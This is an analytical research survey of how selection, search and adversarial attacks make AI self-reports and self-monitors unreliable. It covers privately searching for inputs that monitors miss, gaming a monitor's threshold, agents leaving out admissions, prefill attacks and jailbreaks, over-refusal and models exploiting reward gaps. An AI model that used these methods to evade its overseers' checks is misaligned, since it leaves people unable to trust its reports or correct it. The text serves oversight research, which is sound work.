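Trying inputs at random is inefficient because no try builds on earlier ones. Suppose a report goes wrong only when an input has three particular features, and each feature appears independently in one input in ten. Only one random input in 1,000 will have all three. A searcher who can recognize each feature and keep it while looking for the next needs only about 30 tries, ten for each feature.

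Often there is no such partial signal, because a report is either right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with simulated agents that drove a car or kept a humanoid standing, and that failed by hitting a wall or falling over. They trained a model to predict failures, using data from earlier in each agent's training, when it failed more often. They then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

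With random testing, finding a failure took 1,000 episodes for the median driving agent and 110,000 for the median humanoid. With the predictor, it took 5 and 33. In the selection formula, these figures correspond to a k of roughly 250 for driving and 3,400 for the humanoid. All the starting conditions came from the ordinary distribution, so the search needed no strange inputs. (The researchers also reweighted the results to estimate how often the agents would fail without a search.)

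The method depends on an agent's early failures resembling its later ones. The researchers also tried a simpler search, which reran the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This search took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, and for one agent none of the old conditions still caused a failure. Someone looking for wrong self-reports could likewise learn from an older or weaker model, if the two models fail in similar places. All four of Gondil's models mispredicted themselves most often near their refusal boundaries, which suggests some overlap, although the boundaries may fall on different requests for each model.

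Clustering also helps a searcher because a failure found by luck may have many others near it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied this in image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. When they added random noise to a photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A typical noisy copy was at a distance of 31.4 from the original, measured across all the pixel values. Using a directed search, they found an image with the same wrong label at a distance of 0.189, about 166 times closer. In a two-dimensional slice through the original and one error found by each method, both errors lay in one connected region.

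Random noise rarely found this region because it spreads its changes over every direction, so only a little of the change points towards the error. A directed search can make the whole change in that direction. Text is made of separate words, so these distances have no direct equivalent for prompts. But if wrong self-reports cluster too, only the first one takes 1,000 tries to find, and a searcher can find others by making small changes to it.

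### How far the inputs have to shift

Information theory sets a minimum on how much a search must change the mix of inputs, whatever method the searcher uses. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the inputs that turn up after selection, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

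Sorting the inputs into groups can't increase this divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. So the full shift must be at least as large as the shift between just two groups, failing and non-failing inputs. If selection raises the failing share from e to p, that minimum is

p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))

If searching raises the error rate from 0.1% to 50%, the KL divergence of the selected cases from the original distribution must be at least 2.76 nats, or about 4 bits. We get this minimum by sorting cases into two groups, errors and non-errors, and comparing the size of each group before and after the search. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same two-group reduction, then applies a simpler lower bound, p ln(1/e) − ln 2, where e is the error rate before the search and p is the rate after it. This bound also gives 2.76 nats here.

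Four bits is enough information to pick one option out of sixteen equally likely ones, far less than it takes to specify a whole prompt. The selection formula with k = 1,000 achieves this four-bit minimum exactly, because it makes failing inputs more common as a group without favouring any one of them over another. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the error rate is still low because incoming cases look only slightly unusual. Even a shift of one nat could raise the rate from 0.1% to about 22%.

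A small shift may still take many samples to produce. Developers often use best-of-n sampling, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this shifts the distribution by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Raising the failing share from 0.1% to half requires a shift of at least 2.76 nats, which is impossible under this limit with fewer than 42 candidates.

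But 42 candidates are far too few. The searcher can pick a failing input only if the candidates include one, and the chance of that is about 4% with 42 candidates and 50% with 693. With 693, the formula gives a limit of 5.54 nats, twice the shift that actually occurs if the score records only whether the report failed. Earlier work had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show how far off it can be. In their example of a choice between two equally likely outcomes, the true shift never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many candidates there are.

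### More misses and a higher miss rate

If an overseer relies entirely on self-reports to catch bad acts, every bad act that gets through must have had a wrong self-report, even without any search. This is a tautology, and it is easy to confuse with the separate claim that search raises the error rate.

If a self-monitor misses 5% of bad acts, it will miss about 50 in 1,000 attempted bad acts and about 500 in 10,000. The miss rate, the share of bad acts that get through, is 5% in both cases. Search makes self-reports less reliable only if this rate rises. Checking whether it does requires counting every attempt, including the ones the monitor caught.

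Filtering out the attempts that a model reports therefore doesn't raise the miss rate by itself. The rate rises when the next round starts from the remaining attempts, or when training reinforces them.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post by MacDermott, gives the example of a developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, meaning one with aims that the developer didn't intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, and if it fails, discards it and starts again with another random idea. By Bayes' rule, the model that passes has a 50% chance of being misaligned, even though the test still misses only 10% of misaligned models.

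Now suppose the developer penalises failing the test during training, and any misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. MacDermott expects the developer to end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. The miss rate would rise from 10% to nearly 100%. He presents this as a judgement about how training would probably go, whereas the 50% follows mathematically from the set-up.

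The 50% figure assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently, but a commenter on the post points out that nearly all of them may work, or nearly none. Developers also tend to use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, so retrying gradually turns into optimizing for the test.

### Fixed errors and random errors

How well a searcher can target wrong reports depends on what makes them wrong. Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of a trial as c(x, Z), where the searcher chooses the input x, and Z is all the randomness the searcher can neither control nor observe. Each input x fails with probability f(x). The quickest way to get a failure is to find the input with the highest f(x) and repeat it until it fails.

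If errors are a fixed function of the input, the error probability f(x) is always 0 or 1. A searcher who finds one failing input can reuse it, and it will fail every time. The searcher can also search in advance on a private copy of the model, so that the overseer sees only the successful attempt.

If the report instead has the same chance e of being wrong on every input, with the error drawn independently each time, the covariance is zero and choosing inputs cannot raise the miss rate above e. Retrying still works, since 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one miss when e is 0.1%. But on average the overseer will catch 999 attempts before the first miss. If the overseer cuts off access after one catch, an attacker has only a 0.1% chance of getting anything through. The same policy would not stop someone who had already found a fixed error in private. Researchers have also used simulated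 monitors with random errors during training to test whether a model can learn to evade them.

Random errors are also easier to reduce than fixed errors, which recur however many times the model is asked. If a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time at random, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 2.8%, provided the answers are independent.

Real self-reports probably mix random errors with fixed ones, and blind spots are closer to the fixed kind. Near the refusal boundary, individual responses vary by chance, but the boundary itself may stay in much the same place. A searcher could look for requests on which a model's predictions are wrong half the time, but couldn't choose which predictions would be wrong.

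### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Selection can also weaken the connection between a self-report and the behaviour it describes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In each, someone has a goal, such as good behaviour, but selects on a metric, such as a favourable self-report.

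In the *regressional* variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. A developer might have a model write and rate many patches, then keep those with the highest ratings. Some of these will be good, and some will be overrated. If quality and rating error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, on average half of a top patch's lead over the average rating is error.

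Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, suggests that it is the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. But the right discount depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if very large errors are common enough, selecting harder on the metric can be useless or harmful. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection keeps helping when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, and gets steadily worse as large errors become more common. Self-reports with blind spots may have errors of the harmful kind, usually small but occasionally enormous.

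*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the regressional variant to models that promise to follow a procedure. A model that says it will read each file individually can then do so or process them all in one batch. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which it had done. If developers reward only the text, they give the model no reason to prefer the slower method.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selection leads to cases where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Binder and colleagues found that even models trained to predict their own behaviour struggled with long outputs. A developer might check self-predictions on short tasks, then favour agents that predict they can complete the most work. This would push the agents towards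 long tasks, where their predictions could be much worse. *Embedded Agency* warns that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour can change abruptly.

In the *causal* variant, the person using the metric breaks the link by intervening. Suppose a developer notices that honest summaries usually list what the agent left undone, and tells the agent to end every summary with such a list. The lists will then appear whether or not the agent is being honest, so they are weaker evidence of honesty, even if the developer's original observation was correct.

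The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with different goals. An attacker who knows that an overseer accepts any work with a clean self-report can look for harmful tasks that still get clean reports. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect, named after a possibly invented story in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model for every fault it admits might get a model that commits more small faults and admits them all.

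Only the adversarial variant needs an intelligent opponent. The regressional and extremal variants need only selection, and in the causal variant the developer causes the failure. Attackers and red-teamers are clearly opponents, but training is harder to classify. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) distinguishes exploitation elicited by adversarial inputs from exploitation that emerges through optimization, and studies models that exploit gaps in regulations because doing so increases their reward. A model that learned in this way to exploit its overseer's trust in self-reports would fit the cobra effect, even if nobody had attacked it and it had no hostile intent.

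## Whether searches end at the boundary or far from it

A search can raise the rate of wrong self-reports by finding either boundary failures or blind spots, but an overseer needs to know which. If most of the errors lie near the boundary, the overseer can distrust cases there or move the boundary. Neither measure helps with a blind spot, where the case looks clear but the report is wrong.

Theoretical work on incentives predicts that cases will gather at the threshold of whatever check applies to them, but work on the geometry of image classifiers predicts that errors lie close to almost all inputs, even those that look clear-cut.

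### Why a check gathers cases at its threshold

A driver who would like to do 90 on a road with a strict limit of 70 will usually drive at 70. The limit binds, meaning it rules out the speed the driver would otherwise have chosen. If options get steadily worse the further they are from the forbidden favourite, the best permitted option is at the limit, because a small step towards the favourite would improve any option further inside. The limit makes no difference to someone who would have driven at 60 anyway.

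This reasoning depends on the options getting steadily worse. If the driver could take a train that is nearly as quick, the best permitted option may be the train rather than driving at 70.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, applied the idea to AI systems under the name "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose designers add a penalty that they think rules out every version of the option it scores as best. The next-best option may then be the most similar one that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, if designers build an AI to make people happy but forbid it to give them heroin, it may well find another drug with much the same effect.

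*Nearest unblocked strategy* lists three conditions for expecting a search to end near the boundary. The AI must be searching for whatever meets its original criterion, the domain must be too rich for the designers to describe every strategy close to the blocked one, and the AI must lack a complete specification of what the designers value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer can check every square. Tax and safety laws often meet all three, and firms sometimes replace a banned practice with one that barely complies.

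The nearest unblocked strategy may still be far from the boundary. The same article gives the example of an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid this, the program may start throwing its queen onto the left edge, which is as far from the forbidden squares as the board allows, because its faulty scoring rates that move about as highly. The two moves are similar in whatever makes the program choose them, and the programmers' check may not measure that.

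*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the gathering of cases at a threshold as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and can change an input, at a cost, before Jury judges it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. A Contestant who changes a rejected input picks the accepted input that costs least to reach. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads, but they would have no reason to buy more than the rule required.

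### A worked example

Suppose a monitor blocks 1,000 requests, spread evenly from 0 to 5 units above its threshold. Getting a request through is worth 1 to the person making it, and each unit they move it subtracts 2 from that value. Moving a request d units to the threshold is worthwhile only if 2d is less than 1, so only the 100 requests (10%) less than 0.5 units above the threshold move. They all stop at the threshold, since moving further would subtract more and gain nothing.

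This produces a noticeable cluster of requests. Suppose ordinary requests just below the threshold have the same density as the blocked ones above it, 200 per unit. The 0.1 units just below the threshold would then contain 20 ordinary requests and 100 that had moved there. An overseer who inspected only requests that narrowly passed would find that five in six had moved.

Random error in the monitor makes the pile smaller and less sharp. If the monitor's score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, people do best to aim about 0.12 below the threshold, where a request passes 88% of the time. Moving is worthwhile only for people whose requests start within about 0.32 of the threshold, so 6.4% move instead of 10%.

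Whether this movement is a failure depends on how the requests changed. If someone drops the dangerous part of a request and keeps the harmless part, the monitor has worked and the lower score is correct. If they reword the request but still want the same dangerous answer, the lower score is wrong. The same question applies to self-reports. If an overseer rejects work whenever an agent admits to skipping files, the agent may go back and read the files, or it may leave out the admission. The report would look the same either way, but it would be true only if the agent had read the files.

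Hardt and colleagues avoid the issue by judging Jury's decision against the original input, so any change to the input counts as gaming. This is fair for unread books, which presumably do nothing for a child's schooling. It fits less well with the paper's own test case, review spam on a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a malware link to get past a filter has made the message less harmful, which is also why the spammer would rather keep the link.

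One remedy in this game is to tighten the threshold by the most that anyone would move to pass, which is 0.5 in the worked example. Every request that was originally blocked would then have to move more than 0.5 to pass, at a cost of more than 1, so none would. But anyone whose acceptable request was within 0.5 of the old threshold would have to bear the cost of changing it. Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind comes close to the best possible accuracy when each input has its own price and the cost of a change is the increase in price. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats the game as one case of prediction that changes what it predicts, also describes the best rule as intractable to find.

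The remedy relies on most bad requests being too far from the threshold to reach it. If a small change could get almost any of them through, the overseer would have to tighten the threshold until hardly anything passed.

### When almost every input is close to an error

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, suggests that this can happen when inputs have many dimensions.

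Take an input made of 10,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its distance from the origin is typically about 100. Suppose the classifier is wrong whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The errors then fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the mean distance from an input to the nearest error is only about 2.3. Moving inputs by 4 in the right direction, which is 4% of their typical distance from the origin, can turn 95% of them into errors. But a random step of length 4 typically changes the first number by only about 0.04.

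Making errors rarer increases this distance surprisingly little. The mean distance is about 4.8 at an error rate of one in a million and about 6 at one in a billion. Arranging the errors differently would not help much either. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result, to show that among error sets of a given probability, a half-space has the greatest median distance from the inputs.

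Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that a trained network can behave this way. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a directed search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the theory limits the average distance to at most about 0.23, so the distance the search found was close to the limit.

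Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image classifiers. A half-space containing 1% of the noisy copies of a small colour image could be 0.23 from the original, while a typical noisy copy was 5.54 away. The networks' nearest known errors were mostly at about the distance the half-space model predicts. For the panda photograph described earlier, the model predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

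More recent work suggests that classifiers also make confident errors almost everywhere. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network reached that confidence. For one standard network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along roughly 10 to 20, so the network was confident about vast numbers of images that no person would recognize as the class. Across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional confident regions were easier to fool, and images lay closer to their confident regions.

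These results don't prove that errors must be close to every input. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a general version of the result for spheres, but only for sets that are "not too small". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats such results as a warning about geometry, not proof that robust classifiers are impossible, since real data may have far fewer effective dimensions. With 20 dimensions instead of 10,000, a distance of 2.3 is about half the length of a typical input, which is about 4.5. Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors below 100 dimensions, and a simpler network with unlimited training data learned the spheres perfectly. But having few effective dimensions protects a classifier only from someone who must stay among natural inputs.

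Whether language models' self-reports have this geometry is unknown, because all of these studies used continuous inputs.

The two theories also conflict less than they seem to. In the half-space example, a search for the smallest change still stops at a boundary, the edge of the error set. Even errors found at random are only 0.34 past that edge on average. But the edge can be far from the point where the correct answer changes, as with the panda in Ford and colleagues' picture, which is not close to being a poodle.

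Where a search stops also depends on what the searcher wants. Gilmer and colleagues ended each search at the first error to find nearby errors. To find the worst errors, they let each search run for all 1,000 steps, which could take it a long way around the sphere. An attacker who wants to make few changes has reason to stop early, while one who needs the same input to work repeatedly has reason to keep going.

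### Three lines that are easy to confuse

"Near the boundary" can refer to three boundaries. One is the monitor's threshold, the score at which a check changes from passing a case to blocking it. Another is the refusal boundary, where the model's behaviour changes. The third is the boundary of the state that a self-report describes, like the moment when the woman in Williamson's story stops feeling cold.

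Suppose a company asks an agent to review twenty contracts and report whether it has read them all. The job is ordinary, so it is far from the refusal boundary. The state being reported is having read every contract, and an agent that has read nineteen is close to the boundary of that state, unlike one that has read five. A second model scores the agent's summary for completeness from 0 to 10, and the company rejects anything below 7.

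If the company trains the agent to avoid rejection, or keeps only the agents that pass, scores will tend to gather just above 7. An agent that has read five contracts might write a summary that scores 7.1. Its report is at the monitor's threshold but far from the other two lines. The margin for error does not explain why the report is false, because the difference between reading five contracts and reading twenty is large enough to detect. The report could equally well be part of a blind spot in which the agent always claims a full review.

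The argument about binding checks therefore applies only to the monitor's threshold. For it to imply that self-reports fail at the boundary, that threshold must follow the line where the truth of the report changes. If it does, the cases that gather there are also fairly mild, because a request that barely passes an accurate monitor is nearly acceptable. With a poor monitor, such a request could be far from acceptable.

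The line where a model starts predicting that it will refuse can also be far from the line where it starts refusing. Gondil found that Llama predicts refusals much more readily than it refuses. With a model like this, a request between the two lines can be far from both. The model will then predict a refusal and answer every time, sometimes after giving its prediction the highest confidence.

### What over-refusal and jailbreaks show

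The best evidence on real refusal boundaries comes from work on over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reduced the final-layer activations for benign, harmful and over-refused prompts to two dimensions. The three kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters, and the over-refused ones often lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which suggests that many mistaken refusals are boundary cases.

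Pan and colleagues also picture jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, as approaching or crossing the same boundary. This is a hypothesis, because they plotted no jailbreaks alongside the other prompts. They also built a benchmark of 8,400 prompts by generating many candidates and keeping those most likely to be over-refused, judged by the direction in which they differed from harmful prompts. This method deliberately searches near the boundary, so the benchmark can't show how often over-refusals in ordinary use lie near it.

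How close a prompt seems to the boundary also depends on which layer of the network researchers look at. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that harmful and over-refused prompts were visibly separate at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. This is only suggestive, because groups that are separate in the full set of activations can overlap in a two-dimensional plot. If the overlap is real, the model has information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt but loses some of it before answering.

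Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation for why models over-refuse even when every training example has the correct label. They define a refusal preference margin for a request:

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to one particular response. Training on a harmful request raises the probability of refusing it. Because over-refused requests affect the model's parameters in similar ways, the same training step can raise m for them too. A whole family of harmless requests could then move towards refusal together. If it moved far enough, the model would refuse these requests every time, and they would no longer be borderline in its behaviour.

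The margin is continuous, which makes it useful for locating requests, but m = 0 doesn't mark the refusal boundary. This is because any particular long answer is improbable, even from a model that is certain to help, while a short stock refusal may be fairly probable. Changes in m are therefore easier to interpret than the value of m itself.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of where jailbreaks lie. Models have partly separate internal signals for recognizing harm and for refusing, and the researchers measured both in Llama 3.1 8B before it began to reply. Ordinary harmful prompts activated both signals and benign prompts activated neither. Successful jailbreaks from one family of attack produced a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, those from another produced the reverse, and those from the third were low on both, close to the benign prompts.

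That remaining family is the best evidence here that some searches end far from the refusal boundary, because its prompts resembled ordinary safe requests, at least on these two signals. But the signals track the boundary imperfectly, since the model also answered prompts that had a strong refusal signal. The comparison also covers only attacks that worked, and it doesn't show how reliably each prompt would work again. A prompt could look benign on both signals and still succeed only half the time.

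### Telling boundary failures from blind spots

To tell whether an error found by a search is a boundary failure or a blind spot, an overseer would need to repeat both the behaviour and the self-report. If the model refuses a request in nine runs out of twenty, the request is close to the refusal boundary, and a wrong prediction about it is a boundary failure. If the model answers all twenty times and predicts a refusal all twenty times, the error looks like a blind spot. Twenty runs is a reasonable minimum, but even if all twenty replies agree, the model might still do the opposite up to about 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

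The overseer should also reword the request. A boundary failure should often disappear after small changes, while a blind spot should remain. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a dataset suited to this test by writing five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless requests that look risky. They then compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted.

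Models with similar overall refusal rates can differ greatly on this kind of test. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals counted as seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The inconsistency score rises when a model processes a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours *less* alike. It doesn't measure how close the prompt is to the boundary, so Mistral's higher figure doesn't show that its refusals were mostly boundary cases. Counting how many of a request's six wordings a model refuses would measure closeness to the boundary more directly, and this could be done with the same data.

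Measuring a case's position relative to the other boundaries requires separate data. For the monitor's threshold, the overseer needs the monitor's score, not just its verdict. For the state being reported, the overseer needs an independent record, such as the number of files an agent opened. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also estimate how far a prompt is from a learned boundary inside the network. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a visual tool for studying jailbreaks, plots this distance for both successful and unsuccessful attempts. Without the unsuccessful attempts, researchers couldn't tell whether the search favoured prompts near the boundary or merely started there.

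Finally, researchers need to compare the errors a search finds with ordinary errors. At least 70% of GPT-5.2's errors in Gondil's test were already in the middle bands. A search of similar requests that found 95% of its errors there would be concentrating on the refusal boundary, while one that found only 20% there would mostly be finding blind spots.

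## What attacks do to a model's account of itself

Most attacks on models are searches for bad behaviour, and any false self-reports they produce are a by-product. The argument about selection therefore depends partly on how often an input that makes a model behave badly also makes its self-report false.

### When behaviour and report come apart

An attack can break both a model's behaviour and its self-report, so that the model does the wrong thing and gives a wrong account of it. This is the worst case for an overseer who relies on self-reports. If an attack breaks only the behaviour, the model's answers reveal the attack. An attack can also break only the report, as when a model behaves properly but disowns what it did. That causes false alarms, and an overseer who gets too many of them may stop asking the model about its behaviour.

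All of these happen in frontier models. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied prefills, which are passages that someone else writes into the model's side of a conversation. They used questions with little at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. In one version, they inserted reasoning in favour of the option the model doesn't normally choose. They recorded whether the model followed it, then asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5's responses split roughly as follows:

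| | Flagged the insertion | Did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to its own preference | 24% | 25% |
| Followed the inserted reasoning | 11% | 40% |

The model gave a wrong report in about 78% of the cases where it gave in to the attack and about 51% of the cases where it resisted, so the two failures were loosely linked here. When the researchers inserted the start of an answer rather than reasoning, Opus 4.5 flagged the insertion but followed it anyway 28% of the time, and resisted without flagging it 12% of the time.

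These figures depend heavily on how the question is asked. With the most effective prompting the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. It never flagged untouched text in the preference test, but false alarms were common elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that most of its successful coding work was its own. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful coding work than failed work, which suggests that its answers were partly about taking credit.

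Some correct reports also depended on a cue that was easy to remove. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some of the messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a reason for thinking that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often it said the text wasn't its own. An attacker who formatted the text properly would have removed the cue without trying to make the self-report wrong.

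### Self-monitoring under static and adaptive attacks

Static attacks are fixed in advance, while adaptive attacks are adjusted to the defence being tested. A self-monitor that does well against static attacks may do much worse against adaptive ones, because an adaptive attacker can keep trying until something gets past the monitor.

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tested self-monitoring under both kinds of attack. They studied whether models obey an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's standing instructions outrank the user's requests, and those outrank anything in a retrieved document or email. Models often stop following this order in long conversations. In one demonstration, the developer told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and a user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange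 and never after eight. But when asked directly, it could still tell almost perfectly that both the request and its own reply broke the rule.

The researchers built two self-monitors that use this ability. An input check runs alongside the model's main response and prompts the same model to judge whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If the answer is yes, the system discards the response and starts again with a warning added. An output check prompts the model to judge whether a completed draft breaks a higher-ranking instruction and, if the answer is yes, to rewrite it.

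On GPT-5.3, self-monitoring cut non-compliance by 86% under static attacks and by 45% under adaptive ones. Several other things changed between the two tests, so the difference may not be due to adaptation alone. The static test used 541 conflicts over things like capital letters, word counts and forbidden words. The adaptive test used 160 examples from a different benchmark, covering sixteen kinds of task. The 86% apparently comes from the output check, whereas the 45% comes from the input check. The output check cut non-compliance by only 30% in the adaptive test, so the drop is larger when the same check is compared across both tests. Isolating the effect of adaptation would require running the same monitor on the same examples with both fixed and adaptive attacks.

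The attacker in this test was also fairly limited. It was another copy of Gemma 4 31B, with up to eight attempts per example. After each attempt, it saw the target's final response and whether the attack had worked, but never the monitor's reasoning. A stronger attacker with more attempts could probably do more damage.

Both percentages measure how much less often the model broke the rules. That also depends on what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, so neither percentage is an error rate for self-reports. Kariyappa and Suh therefore checked how often each monitor had raised an alarm on the adaptive attacks that still succeeded. The input check had done so on almost all of them. In those cases its report was right, and the model broke the rule despite the warning.

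The output check fired on far fewer of the successful attacks. When it didn't fire, the model had broken a rule and then judged its own draft compliant, so both behaviour and report failed. The low rate is partly a selection effect, because the model rewrites the draft when the check fires, so the attacks that still succeed will mostly be ones the check missed.

The input check's good record also doesn't show that its reports would hold up if more depended on them. An alarm only triggered a warning, so an attacker could succeed without avoiding it. If the system had blocked every flagged message, many of these attacks would have failed, but the attacker would also have been searching for messages that the check missed. The experiment doesn't show how hard such messages are to find.

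### Asking a model whether it meant it

The most detailed study of self-reports after an attack is *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* by Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026). They tested ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their 1,085 harmful requests came from four safety benchmarks. For each request, a model wrote one reply normally and another after a prefill forced it to begin as if complying. The researchers then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Lindsey had used the same question in his "bread" experiment.

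Their main results cover the requests where the prefill changed whether a safety classifier rated the reply as safe. On these, models claimed 25.3% of the compromised replies as intended, averaged across the ten models. The average conceals large differences:

| Model | Claimed its ordinary reply | Claimed the compromised reply | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74 |
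| Qwen3 8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9 |

Qwen3 4B claimed the fewest compromised replies, but it disowned nearly all its replies, including 86% of the ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure recognition by the gap between how often a model claims its ordinary replies and how often it claims its compromised ones. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, barely distinguished the two kinds of reply, so size did not guarantee a wide gap.

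On average, the models disowned 52% of the replies they had written freely. If every wrong answer counts equally, the self-reports were less accurate without an attack than with one, so this attack didn't simply raise a low error rate. An overseer wouldn't count the errors equally, though, because disowning a proper refusal does little harm, while standing by a dangerous answer could do a lot.

Both rates also depend on some debatable labelling of answers that didn't address whether the model had meant its reply. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes said only that it couldn't help with illegal activities, which the researchers counted as disowning the reply. Qwen3 4B sometimes said that it doesn't produce inappropriate content, which they counted as claiming it. A trained classifier did most of the labelling, and its agreement with human labels was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

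The right answer is also unclear, because the prefill supplied only the opening words and the model wrote the rest itself. Nguyen and colleagues treat "yes, I meant it" as wrong because the model would usually have refused without the prefill. That standard is reasonable for oversight, but it makes the correct answer depend on what the model would have done in another situation.

The researchers chose prefills for how well they produced harmful replies, not for how the models answered the follow-up question, so 25.3% is roughly the error rate when nobody is trying to corrupt the report. The models always gave their most probable response, so errors would recur if someone repeated the same conversation. An attacker who wanted to corrupt the report could keep only the prefills that a model stood by afterwards.

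### A second question with a different answer

Nguyen and colleagues also asked, in separate conversations, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters almost always said no, whether or not the reply had been compromised. Qwen3 14B had been the best of the ten models at telling compromised replies from ordinary ones, yet its answers to this question were useless for detecting tampering. Its answers to the two questions don't necessarily contradict each other, since a reply could be accidental without anyone having interfered. But an overseer who asked only the second question would have missed almost all the compromised replies.

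Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did distinguish the two kinds of reply when asked about tampering, with gaps of 24 and 27 points. Llama's gap was smaller than on the question about intention, and Gemma's was larger.

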